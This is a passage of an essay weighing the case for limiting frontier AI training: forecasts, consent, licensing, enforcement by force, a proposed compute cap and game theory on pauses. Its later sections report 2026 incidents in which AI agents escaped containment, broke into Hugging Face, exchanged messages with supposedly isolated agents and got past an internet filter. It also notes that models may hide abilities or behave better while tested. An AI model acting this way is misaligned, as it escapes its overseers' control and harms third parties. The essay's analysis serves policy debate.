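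Sceptics point out that the warnings of 2023 have not come true, even though developers have since trained much more capable models. How much this should reassure anyone depends on when the people who gave the warnings expected the catastrophe. Suppose that in 2023 someone put its probability at 20%, spread evenly over twenty years. After three years without a catastrophe, she should lower her estimate only slightly, to about 17.5%. If she had spread the same 20% over four years, she should lower it to about 6%.

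Many of the warnings had no date. The best-known statement of 2023 called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but included no date or probability. It therefore cannot be tested as a forecast, and the absence of a catastrophe since then does not refute it. Some less serious events of the kind researchers feared did happen in 2026, when AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems.

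A warning can also turn out wrong because people acted on it, as Lazar believes happened to some extent with discriminatory algorithms. This is a fair defence if someone can name the measures people took and show that they worked. Without such evidence, anyone could use this defence to excuse any failed prediction.

Accurate short-range forecasts are good evidence that a forecaster can predict some steps towards catastrophe, but poor evidence that she can predict others. If she correctly predicted the Olympiad result, and many results like it, she deserves some trust when she predicts when AI will surpass people at most tasks. But she has not shown that she can predict whether such systems will have dangerous aims, whether their developers will notice, or whether governments will respond in time.

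Tokson's three-part calculation shows how limited the effect can be. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 50% chance that AI more capable than people will arrive by 2040, a 10% chance that it will be misaligned if it arrives, and a 10% chance that it will cause extinction if it is misaligned. He then puts the risk of extinction at 0.5%. If rapid progress persuades him to raise the first figure to 90%, his estimate rises only to 0.9%. To come anywhere near Irving's 50%, he would have to raise the other two figures, and benchmark scores are weak evidence about either. Experiments on whether today's models deceive their developers or resist correction would be more relevant, although he could still doubt that the results apply to much more capable systems.

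## Is limiting a training run comparable to striking first?

Forecasts this uncertain could hardly justify a war. Weaker evidence may be enough to justify a limit on training, because the limit does much less harm to the people it restrains.

Echoa's first strike kills 5,000 people in Echor, whereas a government that limits training runs makes a company leave some of its chips idle or use them for something else. The company and its investors lose money, and some of its engineers may lose their jobs. The government ultimately relies on force, since the police could arrest an executive who defied a court order. But unlike a conscript in Echor, the executive would have had notice of the rule and a chance to obey it, and he would get a trial.

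One reason for requiring imminence was that a frightened state judges its own case. A government that regulates a company is not usually the company's rival, and the company can challenge it in court. But the government can still act hastily or rely on people with a stake in the outcome. Masnick (2026) reported on the blog Techdirt that in June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after someone found a way around their safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. Anthropic shut off access to both models. Whether or not the decision was wise, its effects, unlike a death, were not permanent. By November Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #194*).

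Companies have also stopped and restarted training on their own. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while smaller-scale work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A government could likewise lift a limit and pay the company for lost time, whereas nobody can compensate the people killed in a mistaken strike. But a ten-year halt would be harder to undo, and patients who died waiting for a cure could not be compensated either.

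### What developers are doing

McMahan's examples of people who are liable to preventive force fit AI developers badly. The enemy in his Paralysis Case has written down a plan to commit murder, but no AI company plans a catastrophe. Developers also do not much resemble a man who has only bought a knife, because his knife will hurt nobody unless he decides to use it. Supporters of limits fear a system that does harm even though its developer wants it to be useful.

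A closer comparison is a chemist who keeps an unstable compound in the cellar of a block of flats because he hopes to make a medicine from it. He wishes his neighbours well, but he is endangering them. Most people would let the council make him move the compound before there was any sign of fire, but nobody would let it kill him. So a person can be liable to a restriction even if he means no harm and his conduct falls far short of making him liable to be killed.

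The chemist's complaint is weak partly because he knows about the danger. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that the heads of AI companies also know about the danger of their work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and in 2023 Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

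The complaint is also weak because the compound is already dangerous. If it would become unstable only after five more years of work by other chemists, the council might reasonably let this year's work continue. Sceptics see today's training runs this way, but the incidents of 2026 have made that view harder to hold. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it failed to contain its experimental systems adequately. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that OpenAI disputes this. A company whose systems have already broken into other people's computers can hardly object to rules about containing them. But the attack was far less serious than human extinction, so it supports such rules more directly than it supports a ban on larger models.

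Developers sometimes answer that if they did not build the technology, someone less careful would. Häggström says this explains their behaviour but does not excuse it. It would excuse them if it were true, but by his account the founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, the founders of Anthropic and xAI then distrusted OpenAI, and they cannot all be right that the technology is safest with them.

### Reactors and medicines

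Governments regulate reactors and medicines without waiting for harm to become imminent. In the United States, a company must get a licence before building a nuclear power station and must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants binding safety standards for AI too. A panel he spoke on, summarised in Digital Watch's *Town Hall*, complained that AI companies face far less regulation than the makers of medicines, food and cars.

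Licensing is a good counterexample to the view that every restriction requires an imminent danger. It gives weaker support to any particular limit on AI, because the danger of medicines was well known when licensing began. In 1938 Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe, a year after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than a hundred people. Nuclear reactors are a better precedent, because Congress provided for licensing them in 1954, before the country had any commercial reactors, although the destructive power of nuclear weapons was already well known.

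Medicine regulators also know what evidence to ask for, because a clinical trial can show whether a drug works and what harm it does. Häggström thinks AI companies' safety tests cannot provide comparable evidence about a model, because testers can try only a tiny share of the situations it will meet, a capable model may hide its abilities during the test, and a very persuasive one might manipulate the testers. If he is right, an AI licensing office would have to guess which models are safe or refuse every application. Refusing them all would amount to a ban, which is harder to justify than a licensing requirement.

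### The taxi driver

Häggström's main argument is about consent. In his example, you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and has a 1% chance of ending in a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 when the essay appeared in August 2025. He finds three differences, all of which he says give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. The stakes are also much greater. Finally, the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

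The greater stakes support his conclusion less clearly than he suggests, because AI could also do far more good than saving five minutes. If one of the passengers were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, the jump might be worth the risk. Bostrom's surgery analogy describes roughly that situation. Whether the jump is reckless then depends on how likely the patient is to die otherwise and whether there is another road to the hospital. But the driver should still ask the passengers, so the point about consent holds.

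The passengers may refuse as soon as the driver tells them he means to jump the bridge, even if it is an hour away. The distance affects what else they can do, since it gives them time to argue with him, call his employer, or get out at the next corner. People who object to a training run can also argue and campaign, but they cannot leave to avoid the danger.

Some risks are too small to need anyone's permission. Häggström, for example, would not mind a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI. His own is 2% because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release had a 2% chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than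 not after 35 releases.

Häggström judges the present risk to be at least 10%. That could be true of AI development as a whole, but not of each new model. Ten releases with a 10% risk each would leave humanity a 35% chance of survival, and companies released many more than ten frontier models in 2025 and 2026.

Häggström does not want to give everyone a veto over AI, but he notes that under any weaker arrangement some people could not opt out, so the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would not call it informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a statement organised by Tegmark's institute has a similar condition. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers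 can build it safely.

Voters might well refuse. Mark Beall of the advocacy group AIPN said its poll showed that people would rather have a ban and lose the benefits of AI than leave the industry unregulated. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* advises treating the findings with caution. Beall's comparison also omits the options between a ban and no regulation, which include most of the proposals.

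### What everyone else would lose

Consent is a problem for a ban as well, because patients who hope for a cure have not agreed to wait for it. A patient who dies because a limit delayed her medicine did nothing to create the risk and is not liable to any restriction. Her death differs from that of a bystander in a war, because she is killed by a disease rather than a soldier. But a government that forbids others to develop her medicine acts more like someone who stops a doctor from reaching her than someone who merely fails to help. Medicine regulators do this whenever they hold back a drug that turns out to work, and most people accept it because untested drugs kill patients too. A ban on AI training would need a similar justification, that the models it stopped would probably have done more harm than good.

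One proposal tries to keep this loss small. In November 2026, at the DealBook Summit in New York, Dan Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and had advised several AI companies on safety until hours earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that he would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could still sell access to their existing models and would spend the pause making them more reliable and secure. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked those for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was now necessary.

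He also claimed that the leading companies other than Google have few people working on healthcare, and that some have one or none. If so, patients would lose less from a pause than the companies' promises suggest. They could still lose a good deal, because a general model sold mainly to programmers may also help a university laboratory find a drug.

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs its rival Science Corporation, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This seems exaggerated for the first few years, when inspectors could monitor large data centres without monitoring personal laptops. But as chips became cheaper and algorithms improved, a government would have to watch more people each year to keep the pause effective. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research on algorithms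 from the beginning, and enforcing that would require a government to monitor what scientists work on. Hodak's objection is therefore stronger against the indefinite pause that Hendrycks wants than against one that ends after a few years.

### Force against another state

Police and courts can enforce a limit inside one country, but a worldwide limit must also stop governments that reject it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are willing to see force used for this, as they explain in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect few refusals, because a leader who understood that superintelligence would kill everyone would not want to build it. They concede that some state might gamble if it believed it had a 95% chance of great wealth and power and only a 5% chance of killing everyone. In that case, they want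 powerful states, including the United States and China, to make clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival. If a state went ahead anyway, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept limited military action, and even war if that state chose to escalate.

Bombing a data centre to stop a training run would again have to meet the standards for war, because it would probably kill guards and technicians, it could start a larger war, and no court would hear the other side first. Self-defence is an awkward justification, since a state that trains a model is not attacking anyone. A plea of necessity like Hungary's would have to show that the peril was certain and inevitable under the Danube judgment, and most international lawyers deny that necessity can excuse a war of aggression at all.

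If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that building superintelligence would be "global suicide", the case for attacking a project to build it resembles Israel's case for bombing the Osirak reactor, because the last chance to act effectively would come before the dangerous thing existed. But the argument depends on their near-certainty. A government that put the risk at 10% would be killing people, and perhaps risking nuclear war, to stop a project that would probably not have caused a catastrophe. Dipert would also require that government to persuade other well-informed governments first, which it could hardly do while experts disagree so widely. A state that had signed the treaty and then cheated would have less ground to complain about an attack than one that had never joined.

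Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. The strike shows that governments sometimes use force to keep a dangerous technology from others, but not that they are right to do so. Reichberg and Syse condemned that month's attacks on Iran as wrongful preventive war, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not authorise its members to bomb one another. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States, the two countries most likely to build superintelligence, both have them.

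Yudkowsky and Soares want the threat of force to be explicit, so that nobody miscalculates. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which assessed AI risks for the American government, disagrees. When Shapira asked him in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* whether to get bombs ready in case data centres "go rogue", he answered that "certain things don't have to be said". Harris thinks a formal treaty has no chance because of the Senate's power over treaties, and he expects President Trump and President Xi to negotiate only after an AI accident has killed a great many people. He also says nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped. Without that technology, an alliance might bomb a data centre that was following the rules.

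Fear of AI could also lead to war even if there were no treaty to enforce. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied the variables that push states towards preventive attack to three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A state seemed more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The most important variables concern what leaders believe. According to a finding quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first.

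No state has fought a war over AI, so these conclusions rest on careful judgement rather than observed frequencies. They also concern states that fight for power, whereas an alliance enforcing a ban would fight for safety, though the state it bombed might not believe that. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give further reasons to doubt that war is likely. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and the two leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they think either country might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw the other's systems rapidly improving themselves.

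The nearness of the danger affects what governments are likely to do, even if it has no moral weight of its own. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that leaders may avoid great risks while the size and proximity of the danger are unclear. This creates a difficulty for anyone who campaigns for limits, because a government that comes to believe AGI is close and decisive has more reason to sign a treaty but also more reason to attack.

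Hendrycks and two co-authors have proposed using this fear to keep the peace. Under their proposal, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI, and the prospect of sabotage would deter everyone from trying. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examine the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to basing peace on threats of preventive war and proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could make an attack less likely by giving its adversaries more confidence that it will not use AI to dominate them. If that works, a country that limits its own training gives its rivals one less reason to strike first.

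### How much each measure requires

In the US Congress, even the mildest measures are still proposals. The FRONTIER Act, which legislators are rewriting, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether states may demand more. Such requirements would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small. The more a measure burdens people, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Imminence matters little until a government proposes to use force, and even then the last chance to act must be imminent, not the catastrophe itself.

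| Measure | What it does to people | Evidence required | Closeness required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties and audits | Adds paperwork and reduces commercial secrecy | A plausible way in which the systems could do serious harm | None |
| Prior approval of frontier training runs | Delays some runs and prevents others | Serious concern among respected experts, and tests that help to tell safer systems from more dangerous ones | None |
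| Domestic cap on training | Deprives companies of income and everyone of possible benefits | Good reason to think the cap would lower the risk by enough to outweigh those losses, even if other countries carry on | The harm may be distant, but a later cap would have to be less effective or more burdensome |
| International cap enforced by force | Kills people and risks a wider war | Near-certainty, which outsiders can check, that the run would lead to catastrophe and that an attack would prevent it | The harm may be some way off, but the last effective moment must be close and milder means must have failed |

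## Can limits on training wait for a warning sign?

The case for capping training now is much weaker if governments could impose an equally good cap later. They could let companies carry on until something went wrong, and stop them then. This plan could fail if a cap became harder to impose in the meantime, or if the warning came too late or not at all.

### How a cap would work

How hard a cap is to impose depends on what governments would have to do to enforce it. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that spells this out. The United States and China would run it through a council on which each had a veto, and a technical body would handle the daily work. The main steps are:

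1. Police and intelligence agencies find the AI chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections. Owners move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres) into monitored buildings.
2. Inspectors track new chips from the factory, so that none go to secret sites.
3. At the monitored sites, inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models, which the agreement permits, or training new ones.
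4. Anyone who wants to use more than 10²² FLOP on a training run submits the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
5. Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, or 10²³ to train an existing one further, unless the technical body makes an exception, for instance for medical technology or self-driving cars.
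6. Governments forbid research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help developers evade the monitoring.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit on clusters would affect few private individuals. The limit is also low enough to make cheating slow. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or four years at a more realistic half speed.

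Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which is much harder. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because training leaves copies on many chips, the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

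This kind of cap therefore works only if it takes effect before the training run that produces the dangerous model, so a test that finds the danger in the finished model comes too late. A useful warning would have to come from an earlier, weaker model or from something developers could measure during training.

Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it could do most of the work of building a more dangerous successor, even if it could do little harm itself. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

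### Does it get harder?

Barnett describes fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| What changes | Examples | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips spread to hidden sites or uncooperative states; more countries learn to make them; developers learn to fool the monitors | With difficulty, though they could fix faulty monitoring |
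| Training | Algorithms become more efficient; a new kind of AI needs less computation; developers train one model across many small clusters; research bans fail | Almost impossible for better algorithms and new kinds of AI, difficult for the rest |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one, releases one, or lets one loose that can copy itself | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI; AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections or won't enforce the rules; alliances shift | Difficult for dependence and shifting alliances, possible for the rest |

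The effect of better algorithms is the easiest to calculate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If so, the largest cluster that governments can safely leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate, and is 243 (3⁵) times smaller after five years. The limit of 16 H100s would fall to about a fifteenth of one H100, which a good gaming computer can match. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²¹, below the level at which monitoring under the agreement would begin today.

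The figure of 243 assumes that research continues at its historical pace for five years, so it applies if governments wait, or if they cap computation but leave research alone. It also assumes steady progress, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a sevenfold gain on its own. It assumes, too, that improvements work as well on small clusters as on large ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that the benefit of several of the most important improvements depends on the scale of training, so small clusters may have gained less. The figure also depends on 16 H100s being the right starting limit, and Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses.

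The rate is very uncertain. Barnett reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The limit would fall from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years at the low end, and in about eight months at the high end.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which has long warned about superintelligence, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Some of their evidence suggests that waiting would do less damage than the figure of 243 implies. Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, and Barnett expects this to change slowly, because new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. Monitoring could even become easier. Engineers do not yet have devices that can reliably distinguish training from ordinary use and withstand government tampering. If they had them in three years, a cap would need fewer inspectors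 and interfere less with permitted uses.

Even so, better monitoring would not make an efficient algorithm less efficient or remove a dangerous model that somebody had already copied. In the two-date model, a later cap would therefore probably work less well than an early one, though nobody can say by how many percentage points.

### Promises that depend on a test

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised at some point to stop if a model became too dangerous. Such a conditional commitment specifies a level of ability, a way to test for it, and what the company will do if a model reaches that level before adequate safeguards exist. It is attractive because the company gives up nothing if the danger never appears.

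In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to hold them to these promises. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes the letter in full. Sanders noted that OpenAI had said in 2025 it would "halt further development" if a model's abilities reached a "critical" level, until strong safeguards were in place. The promise is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for grading dangerous abilities.

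OpenAI had just said that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its new model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed, in *Path to Astra*, that the model had reached the critical level, and two days later it began supplying Astra to selected customers. The version it released refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI may not have broken its promise, because the promise allowed work to continue once the safeguards were strong enough. But OpenAI itself judged whether they were strong enough, and it had strong commercial reasons to decide that they were.

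Anthropic made this promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. In February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped the pledge. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Sanders was quoting a promise that Anthropic had withdrawn six months earlier.

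A government can hardly rely on a warning if the company may cancel its planned response before the warning comes. The legislation that Amodei proposes would remove this problem by letting regulators stop a training run themselves, but it would not improve the tests.

Barnett points out that tests often miss important abilities and that nobody has a good way to translate a test score into a level of risk. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may then behave better. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than failing one is of danger. In the two-date model, a government that put the danger at 50% had reason to act early if the warning would fail more than about 7% of the time. Nobody can credibly claim that today's tests are that reliable, though a government that put the danger at 10% could accept much less reliable tests.

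OpenAI's proposal for a series of capability thresholds also depends on tests. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), a company would first have to show that people could see and understand what its model was doing. OpenAI would track ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers can measure this during a training run, so it could in principle provide a warning before the model is finished. But OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. A model that predicts text better is usually more capable, but perplexity doesn't show at what point a model becomes dangerous.

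Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He gives no test for when this promise would apply. Mowshowitz complains on thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei does not explain why he expects to find out in time if he is wrong. The complaint is reasonable, because Anthropic has staked a great deal of money on the belief that developers can build AI safely.

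### What came before the pauses of 2026

AI companies did interrupt their work in 2026, so there is some evidence about which warnings they act on.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. There had been an earlier sign. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and learned this only because of the attack. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 18 August, OpenAI announced its two-week pause in some training.

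OpenAI then had a second escape. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run on 20 September got past a filter meant to keep it off the open internet and questioned another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

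These events give some support to waiting, because the warnings fell far short of a catastrophe and OpenAI responded to them. But it missed the first sign for months, and learned of its own agents' attack only after the victim had made it public. Anthropic and Meta found that their models had also escaped control, but only when they went back and checked after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's August pause did not prevent another escape a month later.

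The warnings showed that companies could not reliably contain their agents, but gave little evidence about whether a much more capable model would try to take control from people, or succeed if it tried.

Anthropic, by contrast, moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said that no safety incident or specific concern had caused it. He said Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security, and was transferring more than a hundred other employees. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied by January.

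If this account is right, a company can slow down before anything goes wrong in its own laboratory. Events elsewhere still influenced Amodei, who wrote in September that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that companies should improve their models more slowly. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives his two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

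Outsiders have little way to check the delay. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pre-training begins. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation in October. The blogger seems right to take this both as a sign that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, and as evidence that Anthropic was presenting old news as leadership.

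### Do accidents lead to lasting limits?

Even if a warning came in time, governments might take a long time to act on it. Harris expects that only a deadly accident will bring Trump and Xi to negotiate, and there are precedents. The 1938 American drug law followed a mass poisoning, and Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

But Japan, where the accident happened, also shut down its reactors and later restarted some of them. Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, states agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents, but they did not adopt a treaty on the safety of power stations until 1994. An accident can create demand for action without determining what the action will be or how long it will last.

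The response to the AI incidents of 2026 has so far been mild. Sanders told the companies that the Senate would act if they did not, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The companies mostly responded with their own measures, which they can reverse.

People also tend to fix whatever caused the last accident, so after a break-in they would probably improve containment rather than cap computation. An accident would probably prompt a cap only if it involved a model that was already too dangerous to exist. By then, according to Barnett, restraint would be far more difficult.

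Public opinion could change in either direction while governments wait, and nobody should be confident about which. Barnett expects people to rely more on AI at work and in their private lives, and AI companies to gain political influence, both of which would make limits less popular. He allows that job losses or criminal misuse could make them more popular. Relying on an accident to create support for limits also means accepting that people will be harmed first and assuming that the accident will be small enough to survive.

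### Building the means first

Governments can prepare to restrict training without restricting it yet, which is what the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* ask for. Dean Ball, a policy writer who also signed it, says in a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz that he expects any slowdown to be temporary and progress to still be much faster than it is today.

Barnett recommends that governments prepare by locating AI chips, keeping chip-making concentrated in a few places, funding research on monitoring devices, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and beginning talks between the United States and China. He thinks these steps would impose relatively small burdens and would be useful even if governments only wanted to slow or steer AI development. Scher and colleagues also propose an agreement that begins with measures to build confidence and openness and adds restrictions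 later.

Even someone who thinks danger must be imminent before any restriction is justified could accept most of this. Officials could still abuse the information, since a government that knows where every large cluster is has more power over the people who use them. That is a reason to limit what officials may do with the information, but hardly a reason not to collect it.

The more serious weakness is that preparation may not preserve the option of limiting training later. Barnett's measures would slow the spread of chips, but none would stop researchers from finding better algorithms, or a company from training a model whose deletion nobody could ever verify. He rates these among the developments that governments could almost never reverse. So a government that only prepares is counting on having its monitoring ready before someone trains such a model, and nobody knows which will come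 first.

Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody can see the point of no return in advance. This is sound advice for measures that impose little burden. But it isn't enough to justify a cap, because the same argument could have been made in 2019, when OpenAI first held back a language model as too dangerous to release. To decide when a cap should start, a government also needs to estimate how likely the next few models are to be dangerous.

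Deliberate gaps between models would give researchers more time to study each one. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that human research was slow enough to leave months between releases, so researchers could study one model before the next arrived. If AI systems take over the research, those gaps will disappear, and they already show signs of shrinking. WPXI reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR thought help from AI was much of the reason.

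The waiting periods that Amodei proposes would restore part of the gap. UA.News reports that he compares them to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. A wait of 60 to 90 days is long enough to run many tests but very short for a legislature, and Amodei himself portrays political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If officials needed a new law to respond to a bad result, the waiting period would end long before it passed, so they would need the power to extend the wait.

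### Rivals who may not stop

Opponents of early limits often say that a rival would overtake whoever stopped. Amodei says that only a few months usually separate one American AI company from the next, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. He rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. As Mowshowitz points out, this is not an objection to a pause that included China. Amodei's case against such a pause would have to rest on his other reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe.

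China may not want such a pause either. According to Alberto, the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* uses game theory and finds that a joint moratorium can be in each state's own interest, which is a reply to the objection from rivalry. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that AI supremacy is worth 100 to the winner and −100 to the loser. If either state races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 1,000, so each state's expected loss from catastrophe is 150. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The table gives our own state's expected result.

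| | The rival stops | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We stop | 0 | −250 |
| We race | −50 | −150 |

When the chance of catastrophe is high enough, each state does better to stop if its rival stops, because supremacy is not worth the risk, and to race if its rival races. A moratorium can then hold once each state expects the other to keep it. At a 5% chance of catastrophe, though, racing against a rival that had stopped would bring a state +50, so it would break the moratorium even if it trusted the rival completely. Fear of catastrophe can therefore support an agreement only if both governments think the danger is large enough. If American leaders put the chance at 15% and Chinese leaders put it at 5%, China would still want to race.

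We can use the same numbers to work out how good verification has to be. If the danger is 15%, we should stop when we are more than two-thirds sure that the rival has stopped, but if it is 30%, we need to be only more than one-third sure. In general, the confidence we need is the value of supremacy divided by the expected loss from catastrophe, so governments that fear catastrophe more can accept weaker inspections.

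Irving goes further and argues that a single laboratory should stop even without an agreement. He denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because the situation is very dangerous and others would find it easier to stop if one company did. In the table, stopping alone has the worst result, so his argument depends on whether others would follow. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced in August, but said he was much less sure than he had been two weeks before.

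Verification would be hardest for research. Scher reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or their equivalent, to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. A government could therefore monitor every large data centre and still miss much of the research that makes its cap obsolete.

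Scher gives some reasons to think the problem is manageable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, which are easier to detect. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. He lists 28 possible measures, including rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident inspectors and automatic reviews of companies' code. Several have precedents, but such powers can go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and no state has ever done so.

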